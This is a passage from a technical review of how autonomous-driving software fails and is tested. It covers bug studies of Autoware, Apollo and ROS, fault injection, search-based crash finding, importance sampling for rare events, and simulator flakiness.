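One of the fixes corrected a fault that depended on timing, although no one had called it a timing fault. Autoware should have deleted outdated perception data when messages from perception arrived late. Because of a wrong variable name, it deleted data from an external source instead and kept using the outdated data. A bench test in which every message arrived on time would not have run the faulty line.

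Chen, Huai and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file, so they may have missed faults that required changes to several modules. The undercount may be small, because a failure can involve several components even when its repair is in one file. Seegers and colleagues attribute the finding about single-file repairs to a study of robotics software by Timperley (2024), who recreated 221 bugs from seven systems.

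#### Evidence from robots

Bug records from robots are relevant because Autoware uses ROS 2, as *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) explains. ROS 2 is the current version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that lets separate programs exchange messages.

In *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020), Fischer-Nielsen, Fu and colleagues examined 224 ROS issue reports by hand and identified 78 dependency bugs. They used the term for cases where a program needs a file, library or other program that is not available, which is a narrower problem than hidden dependencies. Most often, developers had left something off a package's list of requirements. They can easily overlook this because they already have the missing item on their own computers, so the program works for them but fails for someone else.

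Fischer-Nielsen and colleagues estimated that about 16% of 1,354 ROS bug reports concerned dependency bugs. The estimate is rough because nearly two-thirds of those bugs were extrapolated from a small sample. They found five dependency bugs in a sample of 43 reports that did not contain the text "depend", and applied that rate to about 1,200 other reports. Many dependency bugs stop a program from building or starting, so engineers will usually find them before a car reaches the road.

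*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines bugs that are closer to hidden dependencies. The researchers searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects, confirmed 364 interaction bugs, and analysed 121 of them chosen at random. Of these, 83 involved interactions between software components, 18 involved hardware and 20 involved the robot's surroundings.

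Several of these bugs resemble Sanghi's classes. Twelve came from poor synchronisation. In one, a navigation program deleted its old map when a new one arrived. It crashed if a laser scan arrived at that moment and it tried to use the deleted map. Seven others came from mishandled states, such as trying to start a camera that was already running. In another bug, the wrong calibration data made a flat floor look like a slope. The projects include software for robot arms, drones and small mobile robots, so cars may have a different mix of bugs.

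The table shows how much the results depend on what researchers count.

| Records | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, to 2019 | Misused internal interfaces and concurrency faults | 2% |
| 1,331 single-file fixes to Apollo and Autoware, to 2023 | Repairs to data flow, links between modules, and state tracking | 25.5% of labels |
| 1,354 bug reports from ROS projects | Missing or wrongly specified software that a program needs | About 16%, estimated |
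| 1,402 bug reports from ten ROS robotics projects | Faults in interactions between components, hardware and surroundings | 26% |

These percentages don't measure how often hidden dependencies cause failures on the road. Open-source projects probably have more configuration bugs than commercial ones because they have to support many combinations of vehicles and computers, while companies can choose their own. Companies may also have faults that open-source projects lack, for example in their remote-assistance systems.

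Bug records also favour faults that appear often. If a project's users drive 100,000 miles in total, a fault that causes a failure once in a million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Although the records are good evidence that components interfere with one another in varied ways, they therefore provide little information about the rarest failures.

### Changing anything changes everything

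Learned components create dependencies that do not appear in any list of files or messages. Machine-learning engineers call this principle "changing anything changes everything". A learned model combines its inputs, so changing one input can alter how much all the others matter.

Suppose a program estimates distance by combining a camera's estimate with a radar's, and training chooses the weights that minimise the typical error. The camera is typically off by two metres and the radar by one, and their errors are independent. The best weights are 20% for the camera and 80% for the radar. If engineers improve the camera software until its typical error is half a metre and retrain the program, the best weights become 80% for the camera and 20% for the radar.

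If glare later makes the camera's estimate five metres too long, the combined estimate will be four metres too long, compared with one metre under the old weights. Nobody changed the radar or rewrote the fusion code, and the new camera software scored better in its own tests. Keeping the old weights would waste most of the improvement, because the typical combined error would fall from 0.89 metres to only 0.81, instead of to 0.45.

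Correcting an error can also make the car's behaviour worse. Suppose perception software always reports distances one metre too short, and engineers train a planner on its output to copy how people stop. The planner learns to allow for the error. If the engineers then correct the perception software without retraining the planner, the car will stop a metre closer to the vehicle ahead.

An interface test would pass before and after both changes because the distances still arrive on time and in the right format and units. To find the effect, engineers would have to retest the combined system whenever they changed a learned part. A neural network makes this harder because it may have millions of weights, and engineers cannot easily work out which ones a change will affect.

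### One network instead of many modules

Some developers replace separate perception, prediction and planning programs with a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. This removes some dependencies, because there are no longer messages between these programs that could be misinterpreted. Training all the stages together also avoids the mismatch between an improved perception program and an old planner.

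But Sanghi's four classes of failure can still occur, because they arise from how the software interacts with the sensors, the computer and the vehicle. A network trained on images from correctly aligned cameras may steer badly if a camera has turned by half a degree. A network of fixed size may have a steadier running time than software that handles each object separately, but it can still finish late if other programs use the same processor.

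The link between the driving software and the vehicle also remains a common source of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises an earlier study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. About 31% of the bugs involved the interface with different car models. The share is probably higher than it would be for a driverless taxi company, because openpilot runs on many makes of car. Even a team with one vehicle has to maintain this link, as Meka, Gutha and colleagues found when they updated a test vehicle to a newer version of Autoware (*Driving On*, 2026).

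End-to-end training can also create a dependency on software that never runs in the car. In October 2020, openpilot users complained that the system crossed the inner lane line in long bends at night. Its developers traced the problem to the program that had calculated the car's movements for the training data. That program tracked features in video of the road, but at night it sometimes tracked the edges of the car's headlight beams, which moved with the car. It then calculated the wrong path, which the network learned to reproduce. Testing only the onboard software could have revealed the bad steering but not its cause.

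Other dependencies are inside the neural network in end-to-end systems. A modular planner receives a list of objects, so engineers can move one object and see what changes. In an end-to-end network, the link between detecting a car and deciding to brake is spread across many weights, and engineers can study it only through the network's overall behaviour.

The 2025 comparison of eight openly available autopilots gives some evidence that design matters. All four end-to-end systems sometimes failed tests after passing harder ones, but only one of the four modular systems did. The comparison cannot establish that design caused the difference, because it covered only eight research systems, which also differed in other ways. Bug records cannot settle the question yet either. Meka and colleagues note that open-source driving systems now support end-to-end language models in test environments,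 but that real-world deployments remain small.

Waymo's 2025 design falls between the two approaches because its stages pass along both readable objects and learned embeddings. Engineers can change a cyclist's recorded position to test how the planner responds, but the embeddings may still contain information about where the cyclist really was.

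## Experiments that inject sensor faults and search for clashing functions

Bug records mostly contain faults that people found by chance, but researchers also look for interaction failures deliberately. Some use fault injection, for example by misaligning a lidar. Others use search-based testing, in which a program runs many simulated scenes and uses the results of each batch to choose the next, so that the scenes get closer to a crash. Many experiments combine the two methods.

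### A problem from telephone software

By 1992, telephone software engineers were holding workshops on clashes between functions, a problem they called "feature interaction". Suppose a customer has call waiting, which signals that a second person is calling, and call forwarding, which sends calls to another number when the line is busy. If a second call arrives during the first, the system can't both signal it and forward it, even though each function works as specified and would pass tests run on it alone.

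Several driving functions control the same brakes, throttle and steering, so their commands can conflict. Cruise control may send a command to keep up with the vehicle ahead just as emergency braking sends one to stop. Engineers therefore add an integration component, a set of rules that selects which command reaches the brakes. Some of these rules are hard to write. For example, if the car ahead accelerates through a traffic light that is about to turn red, whether to follow it or stop depends on the car's speed, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind.

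### Four functions and one set of brakes

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for clashes between the functions of SafeDrive, a partly self-driving system from the company IEE. Its four functions are cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules to resolve the clashes they knew about, and the researchers tested both. They connected a driving simulator to executable models of the functions, which engineers build before they design the final software.

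Each test contained a car ahead, a pedestrian, one traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. Nine values defined each test, including the pedestrian's position, speed and direction. The search looked for tests in which the self-driving car broke one of five safety requirements, such as avoiding pedestrians or stopping at a stop sign.

To guide the search, the researchers scored every test against each pairing of a requirement with a branch of the integration rules. The score falls from 3 to 0 in three stages:

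- Above 2, the test has not yet run that branch.
- Between 1 and 2, it has run the branch, but the rules have not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one. They would do so if, for example, pedestrian protection ordered 80% braking and the rules passed on 40%.
- Below 1, they have done so, and the rest of the score measures how close the car came to breaking the requirement. At 0, it broke it.

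The search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring tests, mixes and slightly alters their values, and runs the new versions. The researchers compared their three-part score with two simpler ones, running the search with each score 20 times on each system for up to 12 hours.

| What the score rewarded | Failures found in SafeDrive1 (average) | Failures found in SafeDrive2 (average) |
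|---|---|---|
| Running every branch of the rules | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Running every branch, and coming close to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, and replacing a command with a less safe one | 5.9 | 7.2 |

A test counted as an interaction failure only if the car broke a requirement with all four functions running but met it when the responsible function ran alone. Every search, even those that found almost none, reached 100% branch coverage of the integration rules, so a team that stopped testing at full branch coverage could have missed most of these failures.

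IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, chosen at random. They said they had not known about these failures, agreed that interactions had caused all four, and identified ways to change the rules. The total number of faults is less certain, because one badly chosen rule could cause several failing tests. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues later worked on repairing such failures automatically in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020).

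### How a search closes in on a crash

A search can vary a fault instead of the traffic. As a simplified example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stopped van 100 metres ahead. It starts braking when its software estimates that the van is 60 metres away, and keeps braking until it stops. Stopping takes 40 metres, so the car normally stops 20 metres short of the van. Testers inject a fault that makes the van seem further away than it is. They vary when the fault starts, how long it lasts and how many metres it adds, and they score each trial by the gap left in front of the van.

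| Trial | Fault starts | Fault lasts | Metres added | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 15 | 20 m |
| 2 | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 5 | 15 m |
| 3 | 1.8 s | 0.5 s | 15 | 14 m |
| 4 | 3.0 s | 1.0 s | 20 | 20 m |
| 5 (mix of 2 and 3) | 1.8 s | 1.0 s | 15 | 5 m |
| 6 (altered version of 5) | 1.8 s | 1.4 s | 22 | None: the car hits the van at about 10 mph |

The car should start braking after two seconds. In trial 1 the fault has ended by then, and in trial 4 the car is already braking when the fault begins, so neither fault has any effect. The search discards both trials and keeps trials 2 and 3. It combines the duration from trial 2 with the start time and size from trial 3, which cuts the gap to five metres. Making the fault slightly longer and larger then produces a crash.

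A crash requires an error of more than 20 metres that begins before the car should brake and lasts at least a second beyond that point. If testers randomly chose start times of up to 10 seconds, durations of up to 2 seconds and errors of up to 25 metres, about one trial in 200 would end in a crash. Only about one in ten would change the gap at all, so the first batch has to be large enough to include some of these trials to guide the search.

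The timing of a fault also matters in complete driving systems. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected faults into systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They measured the car's safety margin, which is the distance it can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. In one simulated motorway scene, another vehicle changed lanes and cut this margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, they raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer brake in time.

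Simulating all 98,400 possible faults would have taken 615 days, so the researchers used a statistical model of how errors spread through the software to predict which faults would use up the safety margin. In under four hours, this method picked out 561 faults, 460 of which created a hazard when injected. Those 460 occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. The driving software recalculates its plan many times a second and smooths out sudden commands, so most brief errors disappear before they affect the car.

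This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the search. If the 5,000 random injections had come from the same list, about 23 should have hit one of the 460 hazardous faults. Many of the random injections seem to have been milder, such as a single flipped bit in a processor, whereas the faults on the list set a software output to its minimum or maximum value.

### Broken cameras and crooked lidars

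*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies sensor faults that last longer. Its tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. Some are damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of alignment by a bumpy road. Others come from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens or interference from another car's lidar. FADE normally injects one fault at a time, but it combines faults that share a cause, such as headlights that dazzle both the camera and the lidar.

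FADE first runs Baidu's Apollo driving system through a scene without any fault and continues only if Apollo drives safely, so the researchers could attribute any violation in later runs to the fault they added. It then repeats the scene with several versions of a fault. A genetic algorithm favours versions that bring the car closer in time to a collision and push it further from its original path. The search ends when the best four versions stay the same for three generations.

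They ran 100 scenes for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of violations for faults that can affect either sensor.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of line | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Electrical noise, the mildest lidar fault, caused 51 violations, while a broken lens, the worst camera fault, caused 34.2. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar to locate objects, so lidar data can correct for a misaligned camera but not the reverse. The half-degree camera error described earlier may therefore do little harm in a car that also has a well-aligned lidar.

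A reddish shift in the camera's colours made Apollo classify a green light as red and stop, while a yellowish shift made it classify a yellow light as green and drive through.

The search looked for the most harmful angles, so the 95 violations do not mean that 95% of crooked lidars would cause a crash. The result may also depend on the range of angles the researchers allowed. Violations also included blocking another road user, breaking a speed limit and failing to reach the destination, and the researchers did not rate how serious each one was.

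For comparison, the FADE study ran similar sensor faults from an existing benchmark through the same scenes and search. FADE's versions caused more violations for most of the faults that mattered, for example 33.3 against 18.6 for camera noise. When the study replaced the search with random versions of each fault, it still identified every type of lidar fault that could cause violations, but it found fewer violations.

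Tian and colleagues then tested some of the failures on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. For each fault, they selected ten simulated violations at random and repeated the process five times.

On average, the vehicle reproduced 60% of the violations for the covered lens, 62% for confetti, about 80% for each lidar fault and 92% for the torch. The trials confirmed that many of the simulated failures were real, but they could not reveal failures that the simulator had missed, because the researchers had chosen faults that caused many violations in simulation.

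### When the software trusts the wrong sensor

Interaction failures can also occur when no sensor is broken. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes FusED, a tool that searches for crashes in which one sensor is right but the fusion software ignores it. FusED varies the weather, the lighting and the behaviour of six other vehicles around a simulated car running openpilot, a driver-assistance system, without injecting any faults.

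In one scene, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar reported something 3.9 metres away, but the camera software had little confidence that anything was there. openpilot treated the lane as empty if the camera software was less than 50% confident, except when the car was moving slowly near another vehicle. It therefore ignored the radar, and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

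FusED's genetic search rewarded crashes and small distances to the vehicle ahead. It also rewarded moments shortly before a crash when the fused estimate was badly wrong but at least one sensor was roughly right. The researchers tested openpilot's fusion method and one from the software company MathWorks, each on two roads. In these four settings, FusED found 23% to 65% more fusion errors than the better of two baselines, which were random search and the same genetic search without the reward for fusion errors.

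A crash that follows a fusion mistake may have another cause. To check, Zhong and colleagues reran each crash with an ideal fusion method that always chose the sensor output closest to the truth, which is available only in simulation. If the car no longer crashed, they blamed the original fusion method. This comparison requires every other condition to stay the same. They repeated 200 scenes, half with crashes and half without, and got the same outcome every time.

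But they did this by removing the delays between the simulator and openpilot, because they had noticed that late sensor data on a busy computer could change whether the car crashed. Removing the delays made it possible to identify the cause, but it also excluded the timing drift and competition for computing capacity that Sanghi describes.

Zhong and colleagues also improved the MathWorks method by making it track vehicles that were starting to cut in. When they reran the crashes with the new method, it prevented 110 of 130 distinct fusion errors found with openpilot's method and 27 of 52 found with the original MathWorks method. They tested it only on these crashes, so it could cause new ones in other situations.

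### Tracing a crash to one module

To repair a failure, engineers need to know which part of the software caused it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, searched for crashes in which only one of four modules (perception, prediction, planning or control) made a significant error in the last half-second. They tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in four simulated situations, such as joining a motorway and turning left.

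The tool evaluates each module partly by the information it received. For example, planning is at fault if its path collides with objects at the positions that perception and prediction gave it. If the path avoided those positions but they were wrong, planning worked correctly.

In three-hour runs, MoDitector found an average of 216.7 single-module crashes across the four situations, compared with 79.0 for the best existing tool. Of MoDitector's crashes, 75.3 were for prediction, 71.7 for planning, 55.3 for perception and 14.3 for control.

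Wang and colleagues checked these diagnoses by replacing the blamed module's output with a correct one and rerunning the scene. This prevented about 89% of the crashes blamed on perception or prediction and all of those blamed on planning or control. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which would prevent many crashes whatever their cause. The perception and prediction results are therefore better evidence that the diagnoses were right.

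They also added errors to one module at a time in 100 scenes that Pylot had driven safely. Small errors caused failures in only 1% to 3% of runs, and medium ones in at most 17%. Later modules often compensate for an earlier mistake, so a module's score in its own tests is a poor predictor of whether the car will crash.

The method discards crashes in which several modules made errors, which are the crashes most likely to be interaction failures. It would probably discard the Tempe crash. When Wang and colleagues ran two older search tools on Pylot, about two-thirds of the 363 crashes did not fit the single-module definition, typically because several modules had made errors.

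### What testers have to know in advance

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that testing cannot find interaction failures. IEE's engineers had not known about the four SafeDrive failures they reviewed. The researchers supplied a pedestrian, a sign, fog and five requirements, and the search found the combinations that caused the failures. However, none of the experiments compared its results with those of a commercial robotaxi company's full test programme, so they do not show how many such failures existing programmes miss.

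Testers still have to choose which faults and situations to test. Of Sanghi's four classes of failure, FADE's list clearly covers only calibration shifts. It omits drifting clocks, overloaded processors and outdated vehicle states. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes 5,640 fault injections. Its guided tests started a fault when a dangerous situation from a prepared analysis arose, so they too depended on what the analysts had thought of. Engineers can add a delay or a clock error to such a list once they suspect it, but they would have been much less likely to list headlight beams that corrupt a network's training data, as happened with openpilot.

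Tests can also miss failures that depend on how other road users react. Most simulated traffic follows a script or simple rules. Cavaleri and colleagues give an example in which an autonomous car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second autonomous car replaces that vehicle, with the same starting points and destinations, the two cars collide because each reacts to the other. Their search tool, EVITA, looks for scenes in which several autonomous cars make each other change their plans. It produced a wider variety of these reactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool for testing several autonomous cars together.

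A search that keeps only the most dangerous-looking scenes could also discard easier scenes before it reaches one where the autopilot fails. This kind of search works best if danger increases steadily as scenes get harder, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found autopilots that passed hard tests and failed easier ones. It concludes that for some of them, concentrating on the most critical cases is completely ineffective.

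The number of failures a search finds is also weak evidence of how often they will happen on the road. To use FADE's results for a misaligned lidar in an estimate of crash risk, for example, engineers would also need to know how often lidars get knocked out of alignment, by what angle, and how long the car keeps driving before anyone notices.

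## Simulation aimed at rare events

A search for crashes does not show how common they are. To estimate their frequency in simulation, engineers can draw situations at random, with each one as likely as it is on the road, and count the failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that this is slow because estimating a failure probability of *p* per run to within a fraction *ε* takes about 1/(*pε*<sup>2</sup>) runs. For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%, that comes to 100 million runs.

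Those 100 million runs would contain about 100 failures, though chance would typically shift the count by about 10 either way. Ten thousand runs would most likely contain none. At 30 seconds per run, the full set would take one computer 95 years, or 1,000 computers about five weeks, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever the software changed. The 10% is only one standard error, so about a third of such estimates would be off by more than that. To get within 10% at 95% confidence, engineers would need nearly 400 million runs.

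### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let *P*(*x*) be the natural probability of situation *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it does not. The failure probability *p* is the sum of *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all situations. If engineers draw situations with different probabilities *q*(*x*), they can write the same sum as

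*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

because the two *q*(*x*) terms cancel. They therefore run *N* simulations using *q*, give each failure a weight of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *N*.

Suppose a car fails only when another vehicle cuts in sharply and then brakes hard. In natural traffic, the cut-in happens in one run in 10,000 and hard braking follows one time in 100, so the car fails once in a million runs. Engineers alter the traffic so that the cut-in happens in one run in ten and hard braking follows one time in ten. The car now fails in one run in 100. This makes the cut-in 1,000 times as common as in natural traffic and the braking ten times as common, so they weight each failure by 1/10,000.

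In 10,000 runs, the engineers see about 100 failures. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct answer of one in a million. The error is again about 10%, because it depends on a count of about 100. This takes 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

This example is favourable because every failure has the same weight. O'Kelly and colleagues show that a perfect choice of *q* would draw only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing that *q* requires already knowing *p*, so practical methods are designed to approach it in stages.

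### A simulated stretch of Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones (the top 1% in their main experiment), makes similar situations more likely in the next batch, and repeats.

Researchers simulated a car under test and five other vehicles on two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of highway traffic controlled the other vehicles. The method could change those vehicles' starting positions, speeds and angles, as well as 404 neural network parameters that determined how they drove. The researchers tested one driving system based mainly on lidar and another that also used camera images. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during each run.

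The altered traffic boxed the car in, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster. These altered runs produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of plain runs, but the gain in precision could be smaller. For the rarest events with the lidar-based system, 100,000 runs of each kind gave the same estimate of 20 per million, with a standard error of 9 for the altered runs and 14 for the plain runs. Plain simulation would have needed about 2.5 times as many runs to match the precision of the altered runs. This comparison excludes the 500,000 runs used to adjust the probabilities.

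The gain was modest partly because the researchers allowed only limited changes to the probabilities. Larger changes could have made the other drivers behave unrealistically and the weights numerically unstable.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger reductions. They built a model of natural traffic from data on Michigan drivers. Every tenth of a second, each simulated vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. A neural network then learned when the vehicle posing the greatest threat should make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The other vehicles continued to drive naturally.

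Each run's weight is the product of the ratios *P*/*q* for every manoeuvre in it. The table shows how many tests the researchers needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate, and how many plain testing would require.

| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
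| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the trained traffic as with natural traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes carried unequal weights. If the weights had been equal, about 9,000 tests would have been enough.

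The researchers also checked the method directly by comparing 234 million plain simulations with 3.15 million that used the trained traffic. After reweighting, the crash rates, types of crash and impact speeds matched within the precision of the tests. The trained traffic also worked on a second simulated driving system without retraining, and again needed only about one-thousandth as many tests. If it also works across successive versions of the same software, engineers could reuse it after each update.

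For the track tests, a Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The researchers simplified the natural traffic model to finish the tests in a reasonable time, so the 160,000-fold reduction is not comparable with the simulated results. Because the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, the tests covered its planning and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

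### The curse of rarity

Training hostile traffic is hard because almost no training runs contain a crash. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem and defines it as the difficulty of learning about events so rare, in such complex surroundings, that most data contain very little information about them.

A neural network learns by averaging adjustments computed from many examples. Suppose one example in a million contains a dangerous moment, and the rest produce random adjustments that average out to zero. Liu and Feng prove that ignoring the adjustments from the ordinary examples would reduce the variance of the average by a factor of at least a million. They assume that adjustments are about as large for ordinary examples as for dangerous ones, which is most plausible early in training. The problem also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer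 car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

It is separate from the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of possible situations as variables are added, but the two make each other worse. In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If altering one variable's probabilities made the weights uneven enough to require 10% more runs, altering ten such variables would require 2.6 times as many runs, and altering 100 would require about 14,000 times as many. Most earlier methods therefore worked only for short scenes with a few vehicles.

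Feng and colleagues limited the problem by altering one vehicle's behaviour at selected moments. They also discarded data from moments when the surrounding traffic had little effect on the risk of a crash, which removed 99.8% of the training data for the two-lane highway. In a related task, the same training method made no progress when they kept all the data.

Liu and Feng argue that rarity is the main difficulty, whether or not the dangerous events form a long tail. That is true of plain simulation, where the number of runs needed depends only on the total failure rate. But the number of faults matters for importance sampling, because the altered traffic has to produce the conditions that trigger each one.

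### Cheap tests that guide expensive ones

Some recent methods aim to find failures in fewer tests, without estimating how often those failures happen. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026), from a team at MIT and NVIDIA, describes one such method. It uses a "proxy" system that is easy to test, such as a basic simulator, to choose tests for a "target" system that is harder to test.

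The method trains a model on a few target results to predict which other scenarios will fail. It corrects those predictions using proxy results from similar scenarios, and relies on the proxy more where the two agree. It also favours scenarios unlike those already tested, to avoid repeatedly finding the same failure. Across four tasks, including two in driving, it found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other adaptive methods.

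The gain was smaller for a driving planner. About 32% of the tests chosen by the method ended in failure, compared with just under a quarter of random tests. Both the proxy and the target were simulations. The proxy replayed recorded drives whatever the planner decided, while in the target the planner's decisions moved the car. In the regions with failures, the correlation between the proxy's results and the model's predictions was only about 0.15. Without the proxy, slightly more of the method's tests ended in failure (35%), but the failures were less varied.

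The proxy was more useful in a test of how well software detected vehicles in real road images. In this test, the proxy was a synthetic copy of the same scenes. Its results had a correlation of about 0.5 with the predictions for the real images, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in those predictions. Using the proxy still raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%.

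Another way to reduce the number of tests is to start from near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Foresee, which searches failure-free simulated drives for moments when a small change would have put another road user in the car's path. It then reruns six or ten seconds around each moment with a different type of vehicle or a change in the other driver's steering.

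In tests of two driving systems, Foresee found 129% more failures than choosing moments at random, and 38% more than SelfOracle, a tool that looks for unusual camera images. For one of the systems, the researchers also altered every second of every drive, and found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, so it found collisions about four times as fast, but only 40% as many.

Some of the failures it found came from interactions between software components. When another vehicle edged into the lane of a car running Apollo, the planner chose a sharp path to avoid it. The control software then swung the car from side to side until it left the lane and hit a wall, pole or bench that the perception software had not reliably detected.

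Neither method produces a failure rate, because neither weights the chosen tests by how likely they are in real driving. Foresee, for example, can pick any steering angle the simulator allows, and some may be extremely unlikely on a real road.

### Precise estimates that miss part of the risk

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the altered traffic can produce every failure that natural traffic can. If *q*(*x*) is zero for some failure, no number of runs will reveal it. If *q*(*x*) is very small, the estimate is correct on average but may be wrong nearly every time.

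Suppose half of the one-in-a-million failures come from the cut-in described earlier, and the other half involve a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. The altered traffic produces the cut-in failure in one run in 100, but the pedestrian failure in only one run in a million. In 10,000 runs, engineers have a 99% chance of missing the pedestrian failure. They would estimate one failure in two million runs, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. In the other 1% of cases, a single pedestrian failure would have a weight of 0.5 and make the estimate about 50 times too high.

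The results from O'Kelly and colleagues include a gap of this kind. At one danger threshold, importance sampling gave 1,080 events per million runs, with a standard error of 95. A much larger set of 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330 per million, with a standard error of 32. The difference could be chance, since they reported results at several thresholds, but it could also arise if the altered traffic produced too few of some dangerous situations.

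Feng and colleagues tried training a traffic model only on data generated with that model. Crashes became more common during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Once the model had stopped making a particular manoeuvre, the data contained no examples to show that the manoeuvre was dangerous. They solved this by collecting data with a separate, fixed model that made hostile manoeuvres 1% of the time.

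The natural probabilities may also be wrong. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. If a traffic model makes sharp cut-ins ten times too rare, every failure that depends on one gets a weight ten times too small. The confidence interval does not show this error, because it measures only random variation between runs.

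A simulator also cannot measure failures whose causes it does not model. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so their estimates could not include failures caused by clock drift or an overloaded computer. If such a simulator gives a failure rate of one per million trips and an overloaded computer causes another five, the true rate is six, but more simulated runs will only narrow the margin of error around one.

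Engineers can simulate causes they already suspect. For example, they could treat clock error as another random variable, make large errors more common in the simulator, and reweight the results using measurements from real vehicles.

### Simulators that disagree with themselves

Engineers call a simulated test flaky when running it again can give a different result. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flakiness was common in two widely used simulators and could significantly change the results of randomised tests.

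Estimates of how common flakiness is vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites research in which a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs and the software that draws the images. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the figure was 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failed test. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different tests, and "potentially flaky" may be a broader category.

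Importance sampling can greatly magnify a simulator's mistakes. Suppose that in one of the 10,000 runs, a glitch causes a false crash in ordinary traffic. The altered probabilities leave ordinary traffic almost as common as before, so this crash has a weight of about 1, compared with 1/10,000 for a real cut-in failure. That one false crash would raise the estimate from one failure per million runs to about 100 per million.

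Engineers can rerun each crash to check it, as long as they do not assume that every inconsistent result is a glitch. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose computing time and message delays vary, so identical inputs can produce a failure in one run and not in another. If a car has the same weakness, these intermittent failures are part of its actual risk. Removing the delays to make tests repeatable, as the researchers who built FusED did, would leave those failures out of the estimate.

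*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests on several simulators and prioritizing results on which they agree. This should filter out glitches that affect only one simulator. It doesn't help find failures whose causes none of the simulators model, and it could give low priority to a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

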